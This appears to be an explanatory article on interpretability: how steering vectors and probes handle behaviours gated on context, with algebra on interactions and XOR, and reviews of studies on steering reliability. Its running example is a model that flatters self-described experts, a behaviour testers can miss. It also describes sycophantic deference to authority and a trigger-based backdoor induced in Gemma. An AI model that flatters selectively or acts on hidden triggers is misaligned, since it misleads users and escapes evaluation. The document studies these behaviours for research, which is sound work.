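# Context-gated behaviours in language models: conditional and nonlinear representations, and conditional activation steering

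## Steering vectors, probes and behaviours that depend on context

A language model's behaviour is context-gated if it appears only, or more, when the context has a particular feature. For example, a model might flatter users who claim expertise but give everyone else a candid assessment. A tester who never claims expertise would conclude that the model does not flatter users.

To study context-gated behaviours inside a model, researchers work with its activations, the numbers it computes while predicting the next word. They read activations with small classifiers called probes and change them with steering vectors, which push the model towards or away from a behaviour. Researchers using either tool usually assume that a behaviour corresponds to one direction in activation space, and that this direction is the same in every context. That assumption is harder to justify when a behaviour appears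 only in certain contexts.

### Activations and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation, or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries.

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, describes how each layer changes the activation in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result at each position. Each step adds its output to what was already there, so the activation is a running sum, known as the residual stream. Steering is possible because whatever an engineer adds at layer 15, for example, stays in the sum that every later layer takes as its input.

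The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts a human would recognise correspond to directions in a model's activation space. If flattery has a direction, moving an activation along it makes flattery stronger, and the dot product of the activation with that direction, scaled to length one, measures how much flattery is present. The idea is older than today's models. In earlier systems that gave each word a single vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". The hypothesis remains a working assumption, and it leaves open whether a behaviour keeps the same direction across contexts.

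### Computing a vector and adding it

The commonest way to find a direction is a difference of means. Collect activations from examples that show the behaviour and from examples that do not, average each group, and subtract:

v = (mean of positive examples) − (mean of negative examples)

To build a vector that makes a model answer in German, Akar pairs German questions and answers with their English counterparts, takes the activation near the end of each answer, and averages the differences. Each activation also encodes the topic, grammar and tone of its text. Subtraction removes these only if they are similar, on average, in both groups, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states explicitly. If all the German texts had been recipes and all the English ones contracts, the vector would also have encoded that difference in topic.

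To steer, the engineer adds the vector to the activation while the model is generating:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away. If v and α are the same for every input, v is a fixed vector. A related operation removes a direction by subtracting the component of h along v. Removal adapts to the input a little, because it leaves an activation with no component along v unchanged.

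How well a steering vector works depends partly on where its activations come from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) held the steering step constant in three models and varied only the source text and the token positions. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over answers that displayed the behaviour, with no prompt attached. So two teams can both report a "flattery direction" when one team's vector steers much better than the other's.

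Steering can also have side effects, meaning changes in behaviours or abilities other than the target. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, steered three models with vectors for seven character traits and had them answer school exam questions. In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the humour vector cut the average mark by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steering towards the opposite of each trait also lowered marks. The larger Qwen3-32B's marks hardly changed. The main practical reason for a gate is that a fixed vector is applied to every input, so it can cause side effects even where the unwanted behaviour would never have appeared.

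### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that detects a feature in an activation h. It computes the weighted sum w·h + b, where w contains one weight per entry of h and b is a constant, and classifies the feature as present when the result is above zero. To train a flattery probe, a researcher labels a few hundred activations as coming from flattering or candid answers, then fits w and b with a standard method such as logistic regression.

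A probe's weights define a direction, so they can also serve as a steering vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fits a logistic regression to activations from aligned and malicious answers, then scales the weight vector so that steering with α = 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two groups' averages.

Being able to read a feature does not guarantee being able to control it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, fitted a direction for the endorsement of an answer by a "verified source" in five open models. In Gemma-4, the direction tracked whether an endorsement was present, but adding or removing the direction did not reliably change whether the model followed the endorsement. A probe's accuracy shows that information is available at some layer, but testing whether the model uses that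 information along that direction requires an intervention.

### From a description of a trait to a vector

Difference of means needs examples, and somebody has to produce them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated that work in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a method that starts from a trait described in ordinary language and ends with a vector. Several later teams reused it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied it to 240 traits, and Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the fullest account of the steps. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it runs like this:

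1. A researcher gives a capable language model the name of the trait and a short description. That model writes five pairs of opposed instructions and a scoring guide. In Wu and Henriksson's version, one instruction orders the model to agree with users' opinions even at the expense of accuracy; its counterpart asks for candour. The template that Lu and colleagues print also requests 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, none of which may ask for it openly.
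2. The model under study answers every question under every instruction. Bhalla and colleagues used a common pool of 240 questions, which makes 2 × 5 × 240 = 2,400 answers per trait.
3. A third model scores each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present). Answers to the "be sycophantic" instructions stay in the set if they score at least 50, and answers to the opposite instructions stay if they score at most 50. Refusals drop out.
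4. The researcher runs the surviving answers through the model again, records the activations at every layer, and averages them over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the instruction and the question.
5. At each layer, the average for the candid answers comes off the average for the sycophantic ones. The result is one vector per layer, from which the researcher picks a layer to use. Wu and Henriksson took one near the middle of each model; Bhalla and colleagues used layer 24 of 32.

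Steps 4 and 5 average first over the tokens within an answer, then over instructions and questions together. The second average is the one taken over contexts. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately use questions about opinion, ethics, technical explanation, autobiographical reflection and everyday advice, so that no single domain dominates the vector. This is good practice for a trait that a model shows everywhere, but it is a problem when the model flatters only experts, because the contextual feature that matters is either missing from the questions or present in only a handful, which the mean dilutes.

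Step 1 has a less obvious problem. Because the positive instruction is to flatter whoever is asking, the model flatters on request, and its own condition for flattering, if it has one, does not affect the activations. The resulting vector may work well for increasing or reducing flattery, but it contains no information about when the model would have flattered unprompted. To capture that information, a researcher has to build the context into the contrast, for instance by giving the model the same essay with and without a line in which the writer claims to be a professor.

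### How real is the example?

Flattery reserved for self-described experts is a convenient example of a context-gated behaviour, but the evidence for that exact behaviour is weak. Most experiments measure only agreement with a wrong answer, which is narrower than flattery. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of up to about 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a user's mistaken opinion. With the opinion alone, the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Having the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert ("I am a professor in computer science") changed the rate by at most 4.4% in any model, and the activations for the three kinds of user largely overlapped. These models are small and several are old, so the result may not hold for current systems, but it does mean that nobody should assume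 the behaviour is gated on claimed expertise.

Authority has a much larger effect when it belongs to a third party. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added a hint to medical exam questions. The hint always named the same wrong option, and only the person said to hold that view varied. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. When it was a first-year medical student, the hint had almost no effect. This behaviour is context-gated by the definition above, and the gating is a matter of degree.

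Newer and larger models show related patterns. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, found that models generally gave up their first answer more readily when an attending physician or a panel of senior economists suggested the alternative. On economics questions, this framing affected GPT-5.4 only when the model was initially unsure, so the behaviour depended on two conditions at once. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also reports that models defer more to sources the prompt presents as more trustworthy. Kumar and Chopra compared a user who says "I'm a domain expert" with a verified source, but not with a user without credentials, so their test does not measure the effect of the claim itself. The flattering model is therefore best treated as a simplified stand-in for deference to authority, which is well documented.

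### The model's own gate and an added one

Suppose the flattering model exists. Two questions about it are easy to run together.

One question is whether the model encodes the behaviour as gated. Its outputs cannot settle this, since different internal arrangements would produce the same replies. An early layer might detect the claim of expertise and activate a general flattery feature that any other trigger would also activate. A researcher looking at a later layer would then find an ordinary flattery direction, because the gating happens in an earlier layer. Alternatively, flattery of experts might have its own direction. Or the model might represent "expert" and "flattery" as separate features that have an effect only in combination, an interaction that neither direction captures alone.

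The work on authority shows why evidence on this question is hard to interpret. For each question, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the activation without the physician's hint from the activation with it. Adding a question's own difference back to the unhinted activation reproduced 63–82% of the changed answers. Adding the average difference across questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They conclude that the models have no general "trust more" direction. That may be right, but the hinted letter presumably varied between questions. If so, shifts towards B and shifts towards C would cancel in the average, however the models handle authority.

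Averaged directions did work for Kumar and Chopra, who used trivia questions with free-form answers. In Qwen3.5, removing a direction fitted to source endorsements lowered agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by only 16.8. Removing the direction fitted to user endorsements lowered agreement with the source by 10.8 points and with the user by 41.6. Deference to sources and deference to users therefore seem separable inside the model, but there is another possible explanation. Each direction comes from comparing prompts with and without the endorsement, so it may partly represent the endorsement itself. Removing it may then hide the endorsement from later layers while leaving a shared tendency to defer intact.

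The other question is whether an engineer can gate an intervention from outside. This needs no theory of how the model produces the behaviour. It needs a rule g that looks at the input or the activation and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1:

h' = h + α·g·v

If g is always 1, this is the same as adding the fixed vector. The rule might be a probe or a comparison with a condition vector, which is used only to detect the context, not to change the output. Lu and colleagues' "activation capping" is a simple added gate. They computed a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from the other roles it can play, and intervened only when an activation fell outside its normal range along that direction. This made harmful and bizarre replies rarer without reducing capability.

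An engineer could put a gate of this sort on a behaviour the model shows to everyone, for example by suppressing flattery only in conversations about medicine. If that worked, it would not show whether the model has an internal gate. Conversely, a model with a sharp internal gate may not need an external one. If it flatters only experts, and subtracting the flattery vector doesn't harm its replies to other people, a fixed vector is enough.

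Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to use a more poetic style only in creative writing. They trained it on pairs of better and worse answers and added a reward for poetic style, measured with a trait vector, only on the roughly 6,400 pairs that were creative writing, about 2.4% of the data. The finished model wrote stories and poems in a more imagistic, metaphorical register than the comparison model and answered other prompts almost exactly as that model did. The rule restricting the reward applied only during training. The finished model runs without that rule and without a steering vector, so whatever confines the poetic style to creative writing is in its weights.

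## What a single direction can express about a gated behaviour

Any mechanism that confines the poetic style to creative writing must do something like multiply the style by a signal for whether the prompt calls for it, whereas a fixed vector only adds. Simple algebra shows how much of a gated behaviour a single direction can still capture, and what goes wrong when it captures too little.

### The interaction term

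Let b be 1 when a reply flatters the user and 0 when it doesn't. Let c be 1 when the user has claimed expertise and 0 otherwise. Any score that depends only on these two features has the form

score = w0 + w1·b + w2·c + w3·b·c

The formula has as many weights as there are combinations of b and c (four), so it can match any pattern of scores. The weight w1 is the effect of flattery when nobody has claimed expertise, and w2 is the effect of the claim when the reply is candid. The interaction weight, w3, is the extra effect of flattery when the claim is present. If w3 is zero, flattery has the same effect on the score in both contexts.

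If the activation has one direction for b and another for c, and holds no other information about them, a linear probe can only compute w0 + w1·b + w2·c, which has no term for the product b·c.

A single direction can still detect a conjunction, given a threshold on its score. Suppose an engineer wants to flag flattery of experts, where b is 1 for a flattering reply, c is 1 for an expert user, and each is otherwise 0. The score b + c − 1.5 is 0.5 when both features are present, −0.5 when only one is, and −1.5 when neither is, so a threshold at zero classifies all four cases correctly. The threshold supplies the interaction that the weighted sum lacks. But the margin is thin: if flattery can vary in strength, an extremely flattering reply to a beginner, with b = 2 and c = 0, also scores 0.5 and is wrongly flagged.

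XOR is beyond the same probe. Suppose the model normally flatters experts and is candid with everyone else, and the engineer wants to flag departures from that pattern. These are flattery without a claim of expertise, and candour with one, so exactly one of b and c is 1. A probe without the product term would need weights that satisfy four conditions:

- w0 < 0 (candid reply, no claim)
- w0 + w1 > 0 (flattery, no claim)
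- w0 + w2 > 0 (candid reply, claim)
- w0 + w1 + w2 < 0 (flattery, claim)

Adding the two middle conditions gives 2·w0 + w1 + w2 > 0, but adding the outer two gives 2·w0 + w1 + w2 < 0, so no weights satisfy all four conditions.

A linear probe can read the XOR of b and c if the activation has a separate axis for their product, b·c. The score b + c − 2·b·c is a weighted sum of three quantities in the activation, and it equals 1 when exactly one of b and c is 1, and 0 otherwise. Whether a linear probe can read XOR therefore depends on what the model has computed by the layer being probed.

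### What averaging does to a gate

Steering vectors have the same limit when they are averaged across contexts. Suppose a behaviour shifts activations by (2, 1) in context A and by (−2, 1) in context B. The second coordinate is the same in both contexts, but the first reverses, so averaging the two shifts cancels it.

A difference of means built from equal numbers of examples gives

½·(2, 1) + ½·(−2, 1) = (0, 1)

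The part that depends on context is gone. The remaining vector points partly in the right direction in both contexts, but its length is 1, while each real shift has length √5, or about 2.2. Raising the steering strength to compensate would push the second coordinate much further than either real shift does, which risks side effects, and would still leave the first coordinate unchanged.

Now suppose 80% of the examples come from context A:

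0.8·(2, 1) + 0.2·(−2, 1) = (1.2, 1)

This vector is nearly parallel to the shift in context A, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The vector's cosine with the shift in context B is −0.40, so adding it moves activations away from the behaviour in that fifth of the inputs. Even so, its average cosine with the individual shifts is 0.70, higher than the 0.45 for the vector from the balanced mix.

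Flattery reserved for experts is a milder case, because the behaviour switches off outside its context instead of reversing. If the shift is (2, 1) for experts and (0, 0) for everyone else, averaging the two equally gives (1, 0.5). This vector has the right direction but half the length, so doubling the steering strength recovers the expert shift. If the data contains few experts, noise may obscure the shift, but the other examples don't cancel it. An average loses the gated part only when the direction of the shift changes with the context.

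### The two-by-two test

To find out whether an interaction exists, a researcher needs examples of all four combinations. Write h11 for the average activation when the context and the behaviour are both present, with the first digit for the context and the second for the behaviour. The test is

interaction = (h11 − h10) − (h01 − h00)

The first bracket is the behaviour's shift inside the context, and the second is its shift outside. Anything the two shifts share cancels, as does any effect of the context alone. In the example above, (2, 1) − (−2, 1) = (4, 0), which is the part that equal averaging removed. The same subtraction applied to the score formula leaves exactly w3.

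For the flattering model, the researcher could fill the four cells by pairing essays with and without the professor's claim with both a flattering and a candid reply. The replies have to be the same in both contexts. Otherwise, a difference between the flattery given to professors and to beginners would look like an interaction. The estimated interaction will never be exactly zero in a finite sample, so it needs a baseline, such as the same calculation after shuffling the context labels.

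The test also has to run at more than one place in the model. If an early layer holds b and c as a plain sum and a later layer responds only when the sum passes a threshold, the interaction is zero in the early layer but large in the output.

### Truth and negation

The clearest measurements of a reversing feature concern the truth of statements. Although truth is not a behaviour, negation is a context that reverses which statements are true. All four combinations of statement and context are easy to write: "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Australia", and the same two sentences with "not".

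Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran this design on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The truth shifts for affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine of −0.415, so they pointed partly in opposite directions, much as in the invented example. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences ranked a true affirmative above a false one 98.1% of the time. On negated sentences it did so only 7.9% of the time, so it usually ranked the false one higher. Adding the two shifts cancelled the part that reverses under negation and gave a general truth direction, which ranked negated sentences correctly 95.4% of the time.

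Cancellation was useful here because the researcher wanted the shared part. Vicidomini also recovered the part that cancels, without labelling which sentences contained a negation. Singular value decomposition finds the line along which a set of difference vectors is largest, regardless of which way each vector points along it, so opposed shifts reinforce each other. Its leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the interaction direction and 0.157 with the general truth direction. In the invented example, the same method would return the first coordinate, which the equal average sets to zero. Comparing the leading direction with the mean is therefore a quick check for a hidden reversal when nobody knows which context feature to look for, though it doesn't identify that feature.

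What a single direction can express also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes classified affirmative statements almost perfectly but mislabelled nearly all negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction, which does not reverse, for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share.

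"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair a city with its own country. A possible explanation for the reversal is that an early layer represents this pairing but has not yet applied the "not". Poulis and colleagues also suspect that early probes pick up surface features. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tested only layer 7 and one who tested only layer 20 would draw opposite conclusions about whether truth has a single direction in this model.

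### Four possible encodings

A model could produce a gated behaviour from several internal arrangements, and they make different predictions for the tools described so far.

| Encoding at a given layer | Two-by-two difference | Linear probe | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of b and c, with a threshold in a later layer | Near zero here, large later | Reads b, c and "b and c", but not XOR | The behaviour's direction works, and may take effect only in the context |
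| Separate direction for the conjunction | Clearly above zero | Reads "b and c" with a wide margin, and XOR too | Adding the conjunction's direction may produce the behaviour outside its context |
| Different direction in each context | Large, and the two shifts have a low or negative cosine | Fails when trained in one context and used in the other | Weak in both contexts, or backwards in one |
| Product with no axis of its own | Near zero | At chance on the product, where a nonlinear probe succeeds | A difference of means for the product comes out near zero |

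In the last encoding, the behaviour might occur when an activation sits at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but not at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives the zero vector. The product of the two coordinates is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, so a polynomial probe, which includes such products, would separate them perfectly.

The encodings in the table can overlap. A sum that has not yet been thresholded and a product with no axis of its own can be identical at a given layer, where the activation represents the two features but not their combination. They differ in what later layers do with those features. A nonlinear probe can succeed on either, because it can multiply the features itself even if the model never does.

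A conjunction direction and a different direction in each context are also algebraically equivalent. If flattery shifts activations by u outside the context and by u + m inside it, then m is the conjunction's direction, and u and u + m are the two context-specific directions. In practice, the choice between the descriptions depends on how far m turns the shift and on what happens in a third context. With separate directions, a researcher would expect a third direction there, whereas a general direction plus an interaction allows the third context to fall between the first two. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described truth with a general direction plus an interaction on these grounds. They found that the model did not treat every statement as either affirmative or negated. Comparisons between two numbers, for instance, did not always fit either group, so a scheme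 that first sorts statements by polarity would have had no group for them.

### A fixed vector can act conditionally

Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, but its effect can still vary with context because later layers apply many thresholds and multiplications to the result. If those layers were linear, the vector would have the same effect everywhere.

Adding a fixed vector can have a gated effect if a later layer of the model already contains a gate. Suppose a unit in that layer computes b + c − 1 and outputs zero whenever the result is negative, where c is 1 if the user has claimed expertise and 0 otherwise. A candid reply has b = 0. Adding a vector that raises b by 1 changes the unit's output from 0 to 1 if the user has claimed expertise, and leaves it at 0 if not.

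Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used a constant vector to produce a conditional behaviour in Gemma 3 12B. The model had to learn a backdoor, choosing the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. They trained a single vector by gradient descent and always added it at the last token before the answer. On new examples of the same kind, the model chose correctly almost every time. Both the vector and ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on a separate test of whether the model could report that it had a backdoor.

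They suggest that the vector may change the last token's attention queries so that the token takes in information from the trigger only when the trigger is present. When they restored the original queries in every layer but left the vector in place, the trigger stopped working, which they call preliminary evidence. It also matters that training found the vector, because gradient descent could search for a direction that exploits later layers in this way, whereas a difference of means is not optimised to find one.

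Adding a fixed vector can have complicated effects even though the operation is simple, which weakens the common argument that it is too simple to control a complicated behaviour. This also makes failures harder to interpret, since a vector can point in the right direction at its own layer and still have a reversed effect on some inputs because of how later layers process it.

### Inputs that steer backwards

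In practice, fixed vectors fail often enough that researchers have looked for warning signs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Earlier work had mostly reported average effects, but their paper measured the effect on each input separately, by varying the steering strength and recording how the model's preference for the target answer changed. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and two models that are now old, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

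In every dataset, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, and in several datasets it did so on almost half. Where the typical effect was small, the effects often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. A reversing gate would produce two clusters, and Tan and colleagues suggest that some of the behaviours may be several behaviours under one name. They also consider that the model may not represent some behaviours linearly, or that the datasets may be too small or too poor in quality.

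The one feature they found that separated more steerable inputs from less steerable ones was the format of the answer, which had nothing to do with the behaviours. In some datasets the vector worked much better when the target answer was labelled "A", in others when it was labelled "B", and "Yes" and "No" made a similar difference. Answer format explained a large part of the variation in some datasets and little in others. They had randomised which label went with the target answer, so an unbalanced training set could not be the cause.

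### Agreement and separation

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause of the unreliability in the geometry of the training examples, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. A typical question is whether to take $10 now or $100 in a week. Braun appended each of the two answers to the question in turn, recorded the layer 13 activation at the answer token, and subtracted one activation from the other. The steering vector was the average of 250 such differences.

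Two measurements went along with reliable steering. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. The second is separability. Braun projected the activations onto the steering direction and divided the gap between the two groups' means by their typical spread:

d' = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½·(variance of positives + variance of negatives))

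Datasets with high agreement and high d' had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that steering shifted opposite to the intended direction. The share of these inputs ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

The vector lengths are consistent with the cancellation example. Relative to what was needed for steering, individual differences were about equally long in every dataset, but their averages were not. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, which means more of their length cancelled out in the latter. Too little data is unlikely to explain why the average fitted individual examples badly, since in most datasets a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs.

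Braun concludes that unreliable behaviours have nonlinear representations that one direction approximates poorly, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. Logistic regression separated the positive and negative activations almost completely, even in datasets where the steering direction did not. This result doesn't bear on the conclusion, because Braun projected the same 1,000 activations that had trained the classifier, and each had 4,096 entries. With fewer examples than entries, a linear classifier can nearly always separate any two groups, even random ones.

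Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the same idea much more widely, on 38 datasets and six newer models from three families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups. Its overall correlation with steerability was 0.76, and it held up when they controlled separately for dataset and layer. Directional agreement did nearly as well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.82 depending on the model. The link between consistent differences and effective steering looks solid for multiple-choice questions.

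### Low agreement without a gate

The harder question is what low agreement means. A gate that reverses a behaviour would produce it, but so would several other things.

Cancellation is useful when it removes the effect of answer labels. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records whether the answer token is "A" or "B", and the second records the behaviour. The difference between the target and the alternative might be (2, 1) when the target answer is labelled "A" and (−2, 1) when it is labelled "B". These are the same numbers as in the cancellation example, with the same low agreement, but here their average, (0, 1), is exactly the vector the researcher wants. Researchers randomise the labels to achieve this cancellation. We therefore cannot tell from the geometry alone whether averaging has removed a nuisance or a gate.

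Braun's comparison of seven ways to build the training prompts fits this account. Some versions used an instruction or worked examples to ask for or discourage the behaviour, and recorded the activation before any answer token appeared. Agreement between the differences rose sharply, so the original format was partly responsible for the low agreement. Steering did not improve, however, which shows that high agreement does not guarantee a good vector. In every version, steering moved between 29% and 43% of test inputs in the opposite direction to the one intended. Agreement probably rose because all the pairs now contained the same change of instruction, which gives the differences something in common whether or not it helps with steering.

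Noise can also lower agreement. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from one true feature direction plus a random selection of irrelevant features, with no context or gate. Agreement still varied, and it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well the difference of means recovered the true direction. A low value can therefore mean a poor estimate of an ordinary linear feature. Where activations are recorded also matters. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that activations recorded at the end of the prompt have a substantially different geometry from those recorded in the other common way.

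Steering can also fail for reasons that agreement does not measure. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) proposes that a model is far more sensitive to changes along some directions than along others. Removing a steering vector's component along the directions to which the model is most sensitive leaves the vector's direction and length almost unchanged. If the proposal is right, the harmful part of a vector may be too small to detect with cosine similarity.

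### Where the results conflict

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between the separation of the training examples and steering success. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and impressions of Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the free-form answers. The correlation between separation and the average trait score of the steered answers was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero.

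These results conflict less than they appear to, because Bas and Novak measured different things. They used a raw difference, whereas d' and the signal-to-noise ratio divide the difference by the spread. A large gap between two very scattered groups therefore counts as strong separation on their measure but weak separation on the others. They also describe their measure inconsistently, as a difference between activations in one place and between the trait scores of the training examples in another. Finally, they compared it with how strongly the trait appeared in steered answers, whereas the multiple-choice studies looked at how much steering changed the model's preference. If a model already shows a trait without steering, its steered answers can score highly even when the vector has little effect.

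The difference in tasks may still matter. Agreement and signal-to-noise ratio predict shifts in preference between two fixed answers, but no comparable result shows that they predict success in open-ended writing, where most people would want to use steering. The raw gap between the groups appears useless for predicting success there.

A second disagreement concerns steering strength. Braun found that the lengths of individual differences varied little within a dataset and concluded that inconsistent direction, more than inconsistent magnitude, makes steering unreliable. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Both can be true because the distance between two answers' activations at layer 13 can be similar across inputs even when the steering strength they need differs. That strength depends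 on how close the model already was to changing its behaviour.

The word "nonlinear" causes further confusion. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measures how "linearly accessible" a concept is at each layer. It takes the matrix that turns a model's last-layer activations into next-word scores, applies it to an earlier layer, and counts the share of prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of", for which the right word scores highest. Across 24 tasks with two classes of answer, the highest accessibility at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both accessibility and steering. Without them, it falls to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stays above 0.8 in the larger ones.

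Billa then distinguishes three situations. If even a small neural network cannot extract the answer from a layer, no steering method will work there. If the output matrix can extract it, steering with a difference of means works. If only the network can, the concept is present but "nonlinearly encoded", and a difference of means fails. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the network recovered more than half of the answers in three of five task families (sequences, geography and arithmetic), but the output matrix recovered none, and steering had little or no effect.

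That result is not evidence for interactions such as products and XOR, because an ordinary trained linear probe scored above 93% at every layer of the same model, including layers where steering did nothing. The concepts were linearly readable at those layers, but later layers had yet to move them onto the directions that the output matrix reads. This is a good reason to distrust a probe's accuracy as a guide to steering.

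It also may not carry over from single words to behaviours. In Billa's own refusal demonstration, a difference of means worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model, and Wu and Henriksson's character vectors also came from near the middle of their models. A behaviour such as flattery affects hundreds of word choices, so no single word corresponds to its direction.

Of these analyses, the one by Tan and colleagues comes closest to a test for gating, because they sorted inputs by a named feature, the answer label, and compared the vector's effect in each group. The same method could sort inputs by a claim of expertise, or by whether the prompt asks for creative writing. This would require only the four cells of the two-by-two design and a check that any interaction in the activations also appears in the model's output.

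## How language models represent combinations of features

Researchers have looked for interactions mostly in facts, words and board positions, where all the combinations are easy to list. Their results show which of the four encodings occur in trained models, and that interactions often appear where they seem unnecessary.

### XORs with no evident use

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that a model which represents two features linearly may also represent their XOR linearly, even without an obvious use for it. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks found this absurd, partly because N features have about 2^N XORs. He set out to refute it in 2024, but the experiments supported Shah.

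Marks took about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", plus their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of the pairs and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement then had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activation at the final full stop and trained linear probes on 80% of the statements. The probes for XORs of these features classified the other 20% perfectly or nearly so. One of them detected whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a feature with no natural meaning. The result also held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

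A linear probe for XOR is a version of the two-by-two test. Its positive class contains the cells 10 and 01 and its negative class contains 11 and 00, so the difference between the class averages is

½(h10 + h01) − ½(h11 + h00) = −½·interaction

If the interaction is zero, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four cells correctly, which gives an accuracy of about 75%. It can do this by detecting "Alice or not", for example.

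Marks also subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the affirmative statements. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not". The shift in activation from Bob to Alice must therefore have differed between negated and affirmative statements.

Marks also repeated the experiment after shuffling the model's weights, which destroys what the model learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since each word still had its own input vector, but the XOR probe did not beat 75%. Passing the features through many random nonlinear layers was not enough to produce the interaction, so it seems to depend on something the model learned.

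The XOR directions had low salience, meaning that activations varied little along them. The direction of greatest variation separated negated from affirmative statements, and the third greatest separated Alice from Bob. The XOR of these two features appeared only from about the sixth direction onwards.

### Training a probe in a single context

XOR directions cause a problem when someone trains a probe for one feature while another stays constant. Suppose the first feature is whether a reply is flattering rather than candid, and the second is whether the user claims expertise. Their XOR is true when exactly one of the two features is present. If no user in the training data claims expertise, the XOR is true exactly when the reply is flattering, so the probe learns the sum of the flattery and XOR directions.

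When users do claim expertise, x equals −a. If the directions are perpendicular and equally salient, the probe's score is

a + x = 2a (no claim of expertise)

a + x = a − a = 0 (claim of expertise)

In the second case, the score no longer depends on whether the reply is flattering, and accuracy falls to 50%. Expertise was never correlated with flattery in the training data, but it only has to be constant there for this to happen. To rule this out, a researcher would have to vary every feature that the model represents.

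Probes usually generalise better than this. Marks's truth probe, when trained only on Alice's statements, worked on Bob's. Shah replied that basic features are more salient than their XORs, which may be enough for the probe to generalise. Suppose activations sit at +s or −s along the flattery direction and at +t or −t along the XOR direction. The score of a difference-of-means probe is then proportional to (s² + t²)·a in the training context and (s² − t²)·a in the other context. If the XOR is half as strong as the basic feature, the score in the other context is 60% as large as in training and has the correct sign. The sign reverses only if the XOR is stronger than the basic feature.

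Shah gave two reasons to expect basic features to be stronger. Training should devote more of a model's capacity to features that help it predict text. And XORs that arise by accident should get weaker as they involve more features, which would also keep the number of readable combinations from growing exponentially.

### Where the XOR directions could come from

One reply to Marks proposed that models compute each feature slightly differently depending on which other features are present. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among earlier tokens. If one head carries information about both the name and the word "not", it may pass on less about the name when "not" is present. Changing Bob to Alice would then shift the activation differently in negated and affirmative statements. Because each activation has 5,120 entries, a linear probe can detect even a small difference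 if it is systematic.

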